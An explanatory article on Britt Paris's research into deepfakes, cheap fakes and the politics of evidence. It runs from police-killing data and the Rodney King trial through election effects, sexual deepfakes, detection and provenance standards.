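# Britt Paris on deepfakes, cheap fakes and the social harm of manipulated video

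## Who is Britt Paris, and what is the "politics of evidence"?

Britt Paris is an information scholar at Rutgers University who studies how images, recordings and data come to count as evidence, and for whom. With the sociologist Joan Donovan, Paris wrote *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), a report on deepfakes, which people make with machine learning, and "cheap fakes", which need only ordinary software or none. Paris came to the subject after working on police records. Both lines of research concern what Paris calls the politics of evidence, the social process that determines what counts as proof, who may interpret it and whose account people believe.

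### Career

Paris's curriculum vitae (2022) lists a journalism degree from the University of Missouri in 2007, a master's in media studies from The New School in New York in 2014 and a doctorate in information studies from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2018, with a dissertation on the design of a future internet. After the journalism degree, Paris spent a few years doing freelance reporting and editing photos and video. In *SRCCON:POWER Talks* (2018), Paris told an audience of journalists the reason for leaving the profession: "I got too mad."

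In August 2018 Paris joined Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York, for a postdoctoral year in its Media Manipulation Initiative, which studied how political groups exploit the internet and the news media. Donovan, who is now at Boston University, led research there, and the two had already written together about activists who archive data. Paris moved to Rutgers in September 2019 and became an associate professor in spring 2025, according to the Rutgers profile *Britt Paris*. The profile also lists a fellowship at the research institute AI Now, the book *Radical Infrastructure*, and posts in the faculty union and the American Association of University Professors.

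### Counting police killings

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old. The case drew attention to the fact that nobody knew how many people the police killed each year in the United States. Paris and four other researchers at UCLA set out to learn what records existed for Los Angeles County. D. Brian Burghart, who ran Fatal Encounters, a database of deaths built from community reports, had rated the county's records the best of any metropolitan area in the country.

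Currie, Paris and colleagues compared seven databases in *The Police Officer Involved Homicides Database Project* (2015). Five came from government bodies, including the FBI and the federal public health agency, and the other two were Fatal Encounters and the *Los Angeles Times* homicide report. The databases were hard to compare because one agency filed police-involved deaths under "legal intervention", another referred to a "law enforcement officer", and the codes under such labels were often unclear and differed between agencies. The researchers gave up on merging the data into a single file and kept separate files.

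The totals also differed. For 2012, the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Report showed 33 killings by police, and the *Los Angeles Times* listed 39. Currie and colleagues treated the difference as six cases that the authorities had failed to report, and planned to identify them by comparing the lists. That may be too simple, since each list could lack names that the other has. The lists may also have measured different things. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Bad Data*, the team's later essay on the project, points out that the FBI report covers only killings that the authorities ruled justified. Police agencies also chose whether to submit figures, and nobody outside checked the figures they sent. The researchers filed freedom-of-information requests with local and regional agencies to fill the gaps, but got no answer.

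So on 14 February 2015 the team took the files to the public at an event at UCLA. More than fifty people came, including organisers, students, professors and private citizens. They downloaded the files, asked whether the datasets covered the same kind of event, and worked on ways to add missing records or make the gaps visible. Some worried that data collected to hold the police to account might later be used for other purposes. Many people in the affected communities had a more basic objection, asking why their own stories were not enough and why an independent organisation should have to verify what they had been through.

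The researchers called such an event a "counter data action". Counter-data are records that people outside the official bodies gather, or official records that they rework, to challenge the official account. One example comes from the Youth Justice Coalition, a Los Angeles advocacy group whose data the participants also used. LAist reported in 2014 that the group had asked the county coroner for records, compared them with press reports, and counted 589 people killed by police between January 2000 and August 2014.

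The project's main academic product was a 2016 journal article by Currie, Paris and colleagues, *The conundrum of police officer-involved homicides*. It examines what the terms in four Los Angeles County datasets mean, and how detailed, complete and open the datasets are. It also argues that data on police killings are a "rhetorical tool" that can entrench assumptions about the world and extend the reach of those in power.

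Gaps in a voluntary reporting system do not establish that anyone meant to hide deaths, but the claim does not depend on intent, as an episode in the Society for Cultural Anthropology essay shows. In October 2016 the FBI's director, James Comey, told a conference of police chiefs that Americans "actually have no idea" how often police use unnecessary force, and that a narrative of biased police killing Black men at epidemic rates had formed in the absence of data. The FBI ran the voluntary reporting system, and its director could now cite the missing figures against people who described a pattern from experience. The team replied that a steady stream of videos of fatal encounters proved Comey wrong. That overstates what video can do, because footage can establish that individual deaths happened, but not their rate, which requires a count.

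The counting problem remains. In *An Examination of Supplementary Homicide Reports and Fatal Encounters Data* (2025), Dirlam notes that researchers still widely criticise both official US sources for underreporting and error. Counter-data also have gaps, as Dirlam found that Fatal Encounters undercounts the early 2000s compared with the early 2010s.

### The Rodney King video

In the 2018 talk, Paris described the politics of evidence as a set of questions: what counts as evidence and in which settings, who helps collect it, and whose knowledge people value or discount. These questions apply both to missing records, as in the police files, and to widely seen ones, such as the Rodney King video, Paris's historical example.

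On 3 March 1991, an amateur cameraman, George Holliday, taped Los Angeles police officers beating King, a Black motorist, with metal batons. The tape runs for 81 seconds. *LAPD (King Beating) Trials (1992-1993)*, by the law professor Douglas Linder on the Famous Trials website, cites polls in which more than 90 per cent of Los Angeles residents who had seen the tape thought the police used excessive force. Four officers stood trial in Simi Valley, outside the city. In April 1992 the jury acquitted them on every count but one, on which it could not agree. More than fifty people died in the riots that followed.

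Paris attributed the acquittal to how defence lawyers used the genuine footage. They slowed it down, so that King's involuntary jerks as he was beaten looked like attempts to get up, and repeatedly asked the officers whether he was complying at that point. According to Paris, one juror said afterwards that the slow version "made all the difference". Slowing a tape in this way is audiovisual manipulation, which means any alteration, staging or relabelling of recorded sound or images that changes how people interpret them, with or without AI.

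Independent accounts confirm the central fact. Time's *Anatomy of an Acquittal* reports that the defence showed the tape in slow motion and as split-second frames, breaking one continuous beating into "a hundred moments of uncertain meaning". The jury's foreman, Dorothy Bailey, wrote in *What It Was Like To Be On The Rodney King Jury* that jurors saw the tape over and over, at regular speed, in slow motion and frame by frame.

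Speed was only one of the defence's tools. In *Professional Vision* (1994), the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin studied the courtroom exchanges in detail and put more weight on the expert witnesses. They gave the jury a scheme from police training, in which officers escalate force when a suspect is aggressive and reduce it when the suspect cooperates. One expert used it to divide the beating into ten distinct uses of force, with an "assessment period" after each. The question for the jury then became whether King's body showed aggression at a given instant. Sergeant Charles Duke, whom commentators thought the most persuasive witness, pointed at the screen and identified aggression as King lay face down: "The buttocks area has started to rise." A defence lawyer also had frames from the tape cropped, enlarged and mounted in a row, and covered them with clear sheets that traced King's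 outline in thick white lines, so the officers faded into the background.

A second, federal trial a year later used mostly the same evidence, but this time the prosecutors offered a competing interpretation of the tape. The table compares the two interpretations as Goodwin reports them.

| What the tape shows | The defence's reading | The prosecution's reading, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| King runs towards the officers at the start | A charge at Officer Powell | King testified to running after an officer threatened to kill him |
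| King's leg bends while King is on the ground | The first sign of renewed aggression | Muscles jerk after a blow from a metal club |
| The blows resume after a pause | A "period of de-escalation" has ended | Officers are beating a suspect into submission |
| Other officers stand nearby | They are ready to subdue a dangerous man | They are casually watching a beating |

The first column lists what the recording can establish. The other two add motive and meaning, which the tape doesn't show. Officer Powell, who struck the most blows, came close to admitting this under cross-examination. When the prosecutor said that nobody could look at the video and call every blow reasonable, Powell answered, "Oh I can if I put my perceptions in."

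The example best supports Paris's argument by showing whose perceptions a court will hear. Duke testified that training made it possible to know what the officers on the tape had perceived. When the prosecutor asked about King's perceptions, Duke replied, "I've never been a suspect." Goodwin observes that police officers, as members of a profession, can send an expert to speak for what they see, while the people they beat cannot. King did testify at the second trial but, lacking expertise in the law or in the use of force, could not say whether the force was unreasonable.

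The federal jury convicted two of the four officers. The different verdicts fit the view that interpretation decided the outcome, but the trials also differed in their charges, jurors and witnesses. Slow motion does not fully explain the first acquittal, for which Time lists several other reasons. The court had moved the case to a mostly white suburb where many police officers lived, and the jury had no Black members. The prosecution called six witnesses to the defence's 49 and did not call King to testify. One juror believed the officers had used excessive force, but felt bound by the instructions to identify specific blows beyond a reasonable doubt.

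Later experiments suggest that slow motion itself had some effect. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (2016), Converse, Caruso and Burns showed 1,610 people footage of a real murder or of violent contact in professional football. Those who watched in slow motion judged the act more intentional. Caruso told the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, in *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*, that showing people both speeds, as the Simi Valley jurors had been shown, reduced the effect but did not remove it. But slowing the tape should have made the officers' blows look more deliberate too. The white outlines and Duke's pointing finger help explain why jurors might have attributed the added intent to King.

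Television had shown the public only a small portion of the tape. Bailey was amazed in court at how much more there was, and thought that the whole "presented a far different scenario". The defence most wanted jurors to see King's run at the start, which was blurred and hard to make out. Paris's account leaves this out, but it supports the same point, because broadcasters had also chosen what viewers would see, and most viewers took that selection for the event itself.

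### What a deepfake is

The King jurors were interpreting a real event. A deepfake, by contrast, is a video, image or recording made or altered with machine learning, typically to show a person doing or saying something they did not.

The first deepfakes were face swaps. Making one requires many pictures of both the performer in an existing video and the person whose face will replace the performer's. Software uses these pictures to train an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder learns to rebuild the picture from them. Both faces share one encoder, so the numbers come to capture what faces have in common, such as expression and the angle of the head. Each face has its own decoder, which learns that person's features. To swap the faces, the software passes each frame of the performer through the shared encoder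 and then through the other person's decoder. This produces the other person's face with the performer's expression, which can then be put back into the frame. Later versions added another network trained to distinguish fakes from real pictures, and the system improves by learning to produce fakes that this network classifies as real.

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user with the handle "deepfakes", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", who began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous women in late 2017. The technology reporter Samantha Cole brought the videos to wide notice on 11 December 2017 with *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, which described a clip that put the actor Gal Gadot's face on a performer's body. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, Reddit users had built FakeApp, a simple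 program that let anyone run the algorithm.

Paris thought that these early clips would fool nobody who looked closely, and that their makers mainly wanted to play with machine learning and get better at it, rather than to fool people. Paris was struck by the material they chose to practise on, and that they saw nothing wrong with using women's identities without consent as a creative pastime. Lawsuits were hard to bring because each clip involved two people, whom Paris called the face actor and the body actor.

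## What did "Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes" argue, and has it held up?

The 2019 report grew out of a collection of manipulated videos. In *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake*, the talk that covered the King tape, Paris (2018) described gathering 50 of them from the previous year or so and sorting them into six types. For each type, Paris asked what the makers intended, how people interpreted the result and what it implied for society. Some of the videos involved no AI. Paris thought more ordinary manipulation was "equally laden with risk" and was left out of the view, common at the time, that deepfakes were a danger to elections that only new software could stop.

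Paris also doubted that wider access to editing tools would favour democracy. In 2004 the media scholar Henry Jenkins had welcomed "Photoshop for democracy", citing examples such as a picture that put the faces of George W. Bush, Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld on the Three Stooges. Paris answered that white supremacists and misogynist trolls had since taken up the same playful methods.

### The Acosta video

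On 7 November 2018 a White House intern tried to take a microphone from Jim Acosta, a CNN correspondent, during a press conference with President Trump, but Acosta held on to it. The White House suspended his press pass that evening, and the press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, posted a video of the exchange to justify the decision.

Paris traced where the video came from. Someone had turned a few seconds of footage from the broadcaster C-SPAN into a GIF, a short silent animation, which appeared on a conservative site called For America. Paul Joseph Watson of the conspiracy site Infowars then edited the GIF back into the C-SPAN footage. Watson published a picture of the editing software's panel as proof of innocence, but Paris pointed to two places where the splices were visible.

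Converting video to a GIF drops frames, which made Acosta's movements look choppier and more forceful. The posted version was also silent, while the original audio gave no hint of a struggle. Paris took the missing sound as a sign of intent to deceive. This is the weakest step in the account, because GIFs never have sound and the conversion drops frames automatically. Someone may have chosen the clip because it looked violent, as Paris suggested, but the editing history alone is not enough to tell.

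Hundreds of thousands of people saw Sanders's post that day, mostly on phones. Replies split along party lines, with one side calling the media liars and the other accusing the White House of attacking the press. CNN sued, and on 16 November a federal judge ordered the White House to return Acosta's pass temporarily because it had not given him due process. The White House restored the pass fully three days later. The video had helped to justify taking the pass away, but the ruling did not depend on whether the footage was accurate. Paris praised the reporters who had traced the clip back through the networks and got Watson to answer for it.

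### The Pelosi video and the liar's dividend

Six months later a cruder edit reached a larger audience. The clip, in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, apparently slurred her words, first appeared on Facebook on 22 May 2019, according to Nichols (2019). Harwell (2019) reported in *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* that somebody had slowed the footage to 75 per cent of its original speed. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani shared it and later deleted the post. YouTube removed the video, but Facebook refused to. Trump posted a different video, which Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) described as a speech cut to highlight Pelosi's stumbles, with no other apparent alteration.

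Paris and Donovan responded in June with a Slate article, "Beware the Cheapfakes". MIT's *Slowing down footage* quotes their definition, which covers "speeding, slowing, and cutting" as well as restaging events or putting existing footage in a new context. Data & Society credits the pair with coining the term, but Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) had used "cheapfakes" in the headline of *About That Pelosi Video* about two weeks earlier.

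Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, both law professors, had also named the "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake once people know convincing fakes exist. Paris and Donovan called the Pelosi video an example, in a passage that appears in *When fakes are common, liars have cover* (2019), a post on the forum MetaFilter. The passage conflates this tactic with fabricating material to support a lie. The Pelosi video is an example of fabrication, since nobody was using it to escape blame for something they had really done.

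### The spectrum

The September report arranged its examples by how much technical skill they required. Deepfakes, which Paris and Donovan called the "least publicly accessible" way to make deceptive media, were at one end, and manipulations that nearly anyone could carry out were at the other.

| Method | What the maker needed in 2019 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a speaking face | Experimental machine learning, usually with specialist help | A fabricated Mark Zuckerberg talks about amassing power through Facebook |
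| Swapping faces | A program such as FakeApp and many pictures of both people | An actor's face on a pornographic performer's body |
| Editing real footage | Ordinary software | The slowed Pelosi video and the spliced Acosta clip |
| Staging or relabelling | A lookalike, or only a false caption | Footage of an unrelated event, passed off in rural India as evidence of child kidnapping |

The examples at the two ends illustrate the report's point well. The artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe made the Zuckerberg video as satire with an Israeli startup, CannyAI, and it appeared on Instagram while Facebook was refusing to take down the Pelosi clip. The relabelled footage in India required only a phone, and it motivated violence. Forensic software would have struggled with it because, as Paris and Donovan wrote, "there are no pixels out of order". These cases show that crude fakes can do serious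 harm, but because they are hand-picked, they don't show how often crude fakes do so compared with sophisticated ones.

### Experts and the history of evidence

Paris and Donovan used history to explain why a false caption can work as well as a neural network. They argued that a recording never proves anything by itself: "Media requires social work for it to be considered as evidence." Courts have admitted photographs case by case since the 1850s, and nineteenth-century juries often preferred a witness's word, according to Inverse's article on the report, *A.I. created the madness of deep fakes*. Lawyers, judges and expert witnesses gradually worked out when a photograph could count as evidence. In the news, journalists took on the expert role and decided which pictures represented an event. The report's example is the 1991 Gulf War, when cable television showed selected footage around the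 clock. "These images were real images," Fox News quotes the report as saying, and the manipulation lay in how broadcasters selected and interpreted them.

Paris and Donovan saw the same cycle of hype, panic and closure each time a new medium arrived, with social media speeding it up. "Closure", a term from the sociology of technology, is the point at which the groups involved stop arguing about what a technology is and how to use it. In this account, a new medium unsettles the rules of evidence, trusted institutions redraw them, and the experts who do so gain legal, economic or cultural power. If those experts work for people who are already powerful, the new rules will favour the powerful, whatever a recording shows.

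The report drew four conclusions:

- Decisions about what counts as evidence have long helped powerful people defend their privileges.
- Reducing the harm of audiovisual manipulation takes social as well as technical measures.
- The public cannot control these technologies while structural inequality remains.
- The harm will continue unless the groups most exposed to it can influence public media systems.

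Only the conclusion about privilege is a historical claim, and the history is more mixed than it suggests. The Simi Valley jury convicted no one despite Holliday's tape of the King beating, but without the tape there would probably have been no trial. Recordings have also helped people with little power contradict those with more.

### Is the threat new?

Data & Society summed up the findings by calling deepfakes "no new threat to democracy". That doesn't follow from the history alone, because even if people have always had to negotiate the truth of recordings, a large enough rise in the number or quality of fakes could make doing so much harder.

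In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argued that deepfakes pose a new kind of threat. Most of what anyone knows about public life comes from other people's testimony, and Rini argued that recordings keep this testimony honest in two ways. Sometimes a recording corrects a false account, as when a tape contradicts a politician's denial. More often, people take care over what they claim because they know a recording may exist. Recordings are therefore a "backstop" for testimony. If people stop trusting them, testimony about events that nobody filmed also becomes less reliable.

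Joshua Habgood-Coote, also a philosopher, replied that trust in recordings has always depended on social norms as well as the camera. These norms include the rules by which newspapers handle pictures and the penalties for breaking them, and they can survive better forgery. Habgood-Coote also pointed to precedents. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* describes how the portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced a series of pictures in the 1870s showing apparent atrocities in the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. They sold widely and seem to have convinced much of the French public. In the 1920s the New York *Evening Graphic* combined actors, staged backgrounds and stock photographs into pictures of current scandals, often with sexualised images of women.

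Photography survived convincing fakes in both precedents, but those fakes came from professionals with studios, and one newspaper could produce only so many pictures. Norms also work by making someone answerable. The *Evening Graphic* had an owner and a reputation, whereas an anonymous account has neither. Rini's argument also matters for Paris's concerns, because the people who most need recordings are those whose word courts and officials discount, and they would have only their testimony if recordings lost their value as evidence.

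### Persuasion and elections

Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether deepfakes persuade people better than older kinds of fabrication in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). They made realistic deepfakes with technology companies and ran two experiments on a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. In one, participants scrolled through a simulated news feed. Some saw a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others got the same scandal as an audio recording or a text headline. Up to half of the participants found the deepfakes credible, but the audio and text versions were about as credible.

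In the second experiment, participants had to tell real videos of politicians from deepfakes. Party loyalty made little difference to how well they spotted the deepfakes but a large difference to how well they recognized the real videos, which fits the pattern Paris saw in the replies to the Acosta clip. The study is good evidence for the 2019 claim that a deepfake has no special power to persuade. But it measured the effect of a single exposure, and the researchers had made their videos by early 2021, well before current generators existed.

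For several years, elections also supported Paris and Donovan's argument. In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace Labs found no known disinformation campaign that had used a deepfake, according to MIT Technology Review. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* cites an NPR report that deepfakes were mostly absent from the 2020 US election because cheap fakes worked well enough. (Donovan led the Casebook, so it is not an independent source on this point.) As late as December 2023, RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* called convincing deepfakes "curiously absent" from the Israel-Hamas war, although other disinformation was rife.

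Slovakia is the case people most often cite on the other side. Just before the September 2023 election, a fabricated recording of the opposition leader Michal Šimečka spread during the legal pre-election silence, when the media could not discuss it. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost. Some commentators called it the first election swung by deepfakes, but his loss after the recording spread does not prove that it changed enough votes to affect the result.

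Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) reviewed the wider evidence, including the many national elections of 2024, and concluded that generative AI had not had the effects commentators warned of. Changing many people's votes is difficult by any means, and making more false content does not by itself make more people want to see or believe it. This supports the 2019 argument, though a review of past elections cannot rule out that better tools will affect later ones.

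Fact-checkers in the Philippines documented some of what happened as those tools spread. Before the May 2025 elections, the fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph identified 11 likely deepfakes, including a fake speech in Mandarin by Vice President Sara Duterte. Vera Files, a Philippine news organisation, still judged that cheap fakes were more common. A month later, Duterte's allies shared a video of two schoolboys criticising her impeachment trial as politically motivated. Fortune (2025) reported that AI had generated both boys. The video invented members of the public who agreed with the people sharing it, so it did not need to imitate anyone famous or rely on gullible viewers.

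Focusing on impersonation can therefore mislead, as Paris complained in 2018. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as Indian influencers and political consultants who make such propaganda. They found that the word "deepfakes" had an outsized influence on what people fighting propaganda expected, and therefore on which measures they prioritized. Many of the Indian creators made their use of AI obvious because they wanted to persuade voters and because hiding it carried legal risks.

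### When deepfakes became easy

The report's ranking of methods by accessibility has held up least well. In 2019 slowing a clip was far easier than generating one. Now anyone can describe a scene to a video generator and get a realistic result, with no footage to find or edit. Turner reports in *Deepfakes’ Prevalence and Harm Unveiled in Startling Ofcom Report* that 43 per cent of people aged 16 and over told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that they had seen at least one deepfake in the previous six months. That figure counts only the fakes people recognised. By July 2026 there were enough tools for making fake nude images that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) treated them as an industry of their own.

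Some sceptics about deepfakes have changed their minds, including the media commentator Dan Kennedy. He had long used the Pelosi video to argue that nobody needs deepfakes when such a crude trick will do. He later concluded, in *Remember that 'drunk Pelosi' video*, that AI is making disinformation "much more toxic".

Easy generation also makes fakes harder to expose. Journalists exposed the Acosta and Pelosi cheap fakes of 2018 and 2019 by comparing them with the original footage, and a relabelled clip has an earlier, correctly labelled version that someone may find. A wholly generated video has no original, so checkers have to show that the event never happened. This usually takes longer and depends on witnesses, location records or the absence of other footage. The 2019 spectrum does not capture this difference in kind because it sorts fakes by the skill they require.

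### Liars and courts

The same change should strengthen the liar's dividend, since a denial is more plausible when anyone could have made the recording. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such denials in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, then read a response in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen video. The video result was reassuring, but it reflects how much people trusted footage before realistic generators became common.

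Lawyers have already tried the tactic. In 2023, the family of a driver who died while using Tesla's Autopilot wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on its safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and that, as a public figure, he was the subject of many deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about the recordings.

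Forged evidence has also reached court. In September 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski, in Alameda County, California, threw out a housing case after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. The witness spoke in a monotone and kept repeating the same facial expressions. A better forgery would not have these flaws. To get a recording admitted in an American court, the side offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from one witness that it accurately shows the event is often enough. When experts cannot tell real from fake, the jury must again decide whether it believes the witness, much like the nineteenth-century juries that Paris and Donovan describe.

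The committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence has drafted a stricter test, but decided in 2025 to hold it in reserve because few cases had come up. Anyone who called a recording a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence for a jury to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. Both steps could require a forensic expert, so the rule would favour the side that can afford one, which in a case about police violence will usually be the police.

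## Who is harmed by fake video, and why does Paris doubt technical fixes?

In *The deeper danger of deepfakes* (2019), an op-ed in the New York *Daily News* two days after the report, Paris asked readers to "worry less about politicians and more about powerless people". Paris wrote that people were already using faked images against women, people of colour and critics of the powerful, but that reporters paid these cases less attention than the threat to elections because the targets did not hold high office. Paris thought the people most at risk were "those without the means to control what counts as evidence about them".

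Paris gave three examples of women targeted with non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images, real or fabricated, made or shared without the subject's consent. Noelle Martin, an Australian, was a teenager when she found her face photoshopped onto pornographic pictures. Strangers harassed her, and she feared for her job prospects. In the Philippines, according to Paris, President Rodrigo Duterte's legal counsel used a faked sex video of Senator Leila de Lima to justify imprisoning her. The government jailed de Lima on drug charges, so the video could discredit her but not prove the crime. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub faced blackmail by similar means. The Social Science Research Council's research review *Image-based abuse* links the abuse to her investigation of a child rape case.

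The law did little for such people. A court might find a faked pornographic image defamatory and order its removal, but the victim first needed the time and money to bring a case, and copies could survive on other platforms. Paris wanted platforms to adopt stricter procedures for removing or labelling false and defamatory material, and the law to hold them liable for spreading it. Earlier in the same op-ed, Paris had written that labelling had proved insufficient against disinformation, without saying how much good labels could still do.

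### Politicians as targets

De Lima was a senator, so her case doesn't fit well into a contrast between politicians and the powerless. It better fits Paris's remark about evidence, because holding office did not let her control what people accepted as evidence about her.

More recent research also complicates the contrast. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found sexual deepfakes linked to 50 of them. Forty-six of the 50 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

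That figure covers members "depicted in or associated with" such material, which is a loose standard. The researchers found manipulated images still online of eight members, all women, or about 3 per cent of the women in the Parliament. They found 22 members on pages that showed the member's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Many of the other links were leftover search results, and some of those may never have led to an image.

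The imbalance between women and men is still very large. Institutional visibility also increased women's risk of being targeted, the researchers found, so power did not protect them. The researchers did not search for private citizens, so the audit cannot show whether private citizens face more or less risk than these women. Power probably matters more after someone is targeted, because a member of parliament has staff and access to reporters, while a teenager like Martin has neither.

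Paris also argued that sexual fakes silence people. The Nerve, a news site, reported the results of a late-2025 survey of 641 women journalists, human rights defenders and activists in 119 countries. The researchers concluded that generative AI and nudification tools were becoming integral to deliberate attempts to silence women in public life, because the tools make abuse easier to produce and help it reach more people. The survey covered the kinds of women Paris had in mind, but a survey of women active in public life tends to miss those who have already left it, so it may understate the effect.

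### "Configuring Fakes"

Two years after the op-ed, Paris returned to these harms in *Configuring Fakes* (2021). The article compares more than 200 examples of audiovisual manipulation from 2016 to 2021, four times as many as the 2018 talk had covered. It is a comparative case study, meaning that it examines how each case works and where the cases differ. Some examples involved machine learning, and others involved only unsophisticated methods.

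Paris used a chart to classify how people made the material, how they spread it and what harm followed. The chart covers false personation, which means presenting a real person's face, body or voice as doing or saying something they did not. The 2019 spectrum had ranked fakes by the skill they required, which gives little information about their victims. Because the chart includes distribution and harm, readers can ask whether very different methods injure people in the same way.

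The table below applies those three headings to the cases from the op-ed. The last column adds a question that matters for technical fixes.

| Target | Production | Distribution | Harm | Would proof of fakery have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noelle Martin | Ordinary photo editing | Pornographic images on the internet | Harassment by strangers and fear for her job prospects | Perhaps with an employer, but probably not with the harassers |
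| Leila de Lima | A faked sex video | The president's legal counsel used it against her | Public discredit as the government moved to jail her | Only if people in authority had accepted the proof |
| Rana Ayyub | Fabricated sexual imagery | Online | Blackmail and abuse connected with her reporting | It might have weakened the blackmail, but not the humiliation |

Martin's case shows why the extra headings are useful. It belongs near the bottom of the 2019 spectrum in terms of skill, since the maker needed only a photograph and common software. But the pictures harmed her because they circulated where strangers could find them and then find her, and a more sophisticated fake would not obviously have hurt her more.

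A hand-collected sample can show that a kind of harm exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is. Researchers usually learn of cases because somebody reported them, which favours famous targets and striking fakes over incidents that victims kept to themselves. A collection of harmful cases also cannot show what share of all fakes does harm, or whether deepfakes do so more often than cheap fakes. To answer those questions, researchers need a fixed list of people or files and must run the same search for each, as in the audit of the European Parliament. But that audit shows little about how the images affected the women's lives, which case studies can describe.

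Paris ended with proposals for changing "the public's agency over technical systems". Agency here means the public's collective ability to decide how these systems work, which is broader than an individual viewer's ability to spot a fake.

### Can detection keep up?

The usual technical answer to deepfakes is detection, in which software or an expert tries to tell whether a file was manipulated or generated. A common objection is that detection lags behind generation. Jacobsen (2024), in *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability*, cites scholars who call the contest an "arms race" or a game of cat and mouse.

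Detectors will probably lag behind the software that makes fakes, because they learn from existing fakes and a new generator may leave traces that weren't in their training data. Anyone with access to a detector can also run fakes through it and publish only those that pass. Some face-swapping software already uses a similar check during training.

Defenders can keep a detector private and retrain it whenever a new generator appears, and many people who make fakes don't try to evade detection. A detector that lags behind new generators can therefore still be useful. Clear signs of manipulation are informative, though finding none may only mean that the tool is out of date.

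Even an accurate detector can give misleading results when fakes are rare. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine videos. If a platform runs it on a million uploads, of which 1,000 are fake, it will flag 950 fakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be wrong. If a newsroom runs it on 1,000 suspicious clips, half of them fake, it will flag 475 fakes and only five genuine clips. Detection therefore suits a journalist checking a doubtful clip better than a platform checking everything its users post. Jacobsen notes that the news agency Reuters, with Meta, has trained journalists to spot deepfakes.

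More accurate detection would not help with genuine footage that has a false caption, like the kidnapping clips in India. Software that searches for earlier copies can help, but a person must still work out what the footage shows.

### Who certifies the truth?

Paris and Donovan worried about experts who gain power by deciding what counts as evidence, and a company that runs a detector could gain the same power. They expected women, people of colour and LGBTQ people to remain exposed because these groups have less say in what others accept as true. This could happen through false alarms like those in the example above. Someone whose genuine video of police violence is labelled "manipulated" must persuade the company to remove the label, probably while the news is still fresh and the label does the most damage.

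This is a reason for caution, but it applies to any way of deciding what is true. Newspapers and courts also certify recordings, and Paris's account of the King trials shows how badly a court can do it. Removing the software would leave the decision with other experts. It matters more whether outsiders can inspect the method, see its error rates and challenge a result.

*The tensions of deepfakes* makes a broader case against relying on verification. It uses case studies on bodies, politics and ideas of objectivity to argue that algorithms cannot resolve the ethical and political problems deepfakes raise. It also warns that exaggerating the power of deepfakes can hide older conflicts. Both points are close to Paris's, although a verification tool can be worth having even if it doesn't solve the whole problem.

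### When everyone knows it is fake

Detection helps least when viewers already know that a sexual image is fake, because an "AI-generated" label gives them no new information. For example, someone who uploads a classmate's photograph to a nudification app knows the result is fake, and everyone who receives it may know too.

*Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) argues that a deepfake can wrong the person it depicts even if nobody believes it. The paper starts from trespass. Someone who enters another person's property can wrong the owner without damaging anything, because the owner had the right to decide who came in. Similarly, according to the paper, a deepfake can violate a person's authority over what counts as their own action by using their identity as raw material. This matches Paris's objection to the first face-swap videos.

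The argument shows that a fake can wrong someone without deceiving anyone, but deception can still matter. Martin had reason to worry that an employer might think the pictures were real, and a blackmailer's threat is stronger if the victim's family or colleagues would believe the video. Proof of fakery can help in those situations, but it cannot restore the victim's control over the image.

This limit affects a large part of the problem. *Deepfakes at Face Value* cites a 2019 count by Ajder and colleagues, in which non-consensual pornography made up 96 per cent of deepfake videos online. That share may have changed since realistic video generators became common, and the count measured videos rather than people harmed. But it supports Paris's complaint that a debate about elections had overlooked what most people were using deepfakes for.

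### Provenance

Provenance systems avoid the arms race by recording where a file came from instead of searching it for signs of forgery. The best-known open standard is C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or editing program that follows it creates a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash along with details such as the time and the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which confirms who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since. Editing software can add each later change to the record and sign it again.

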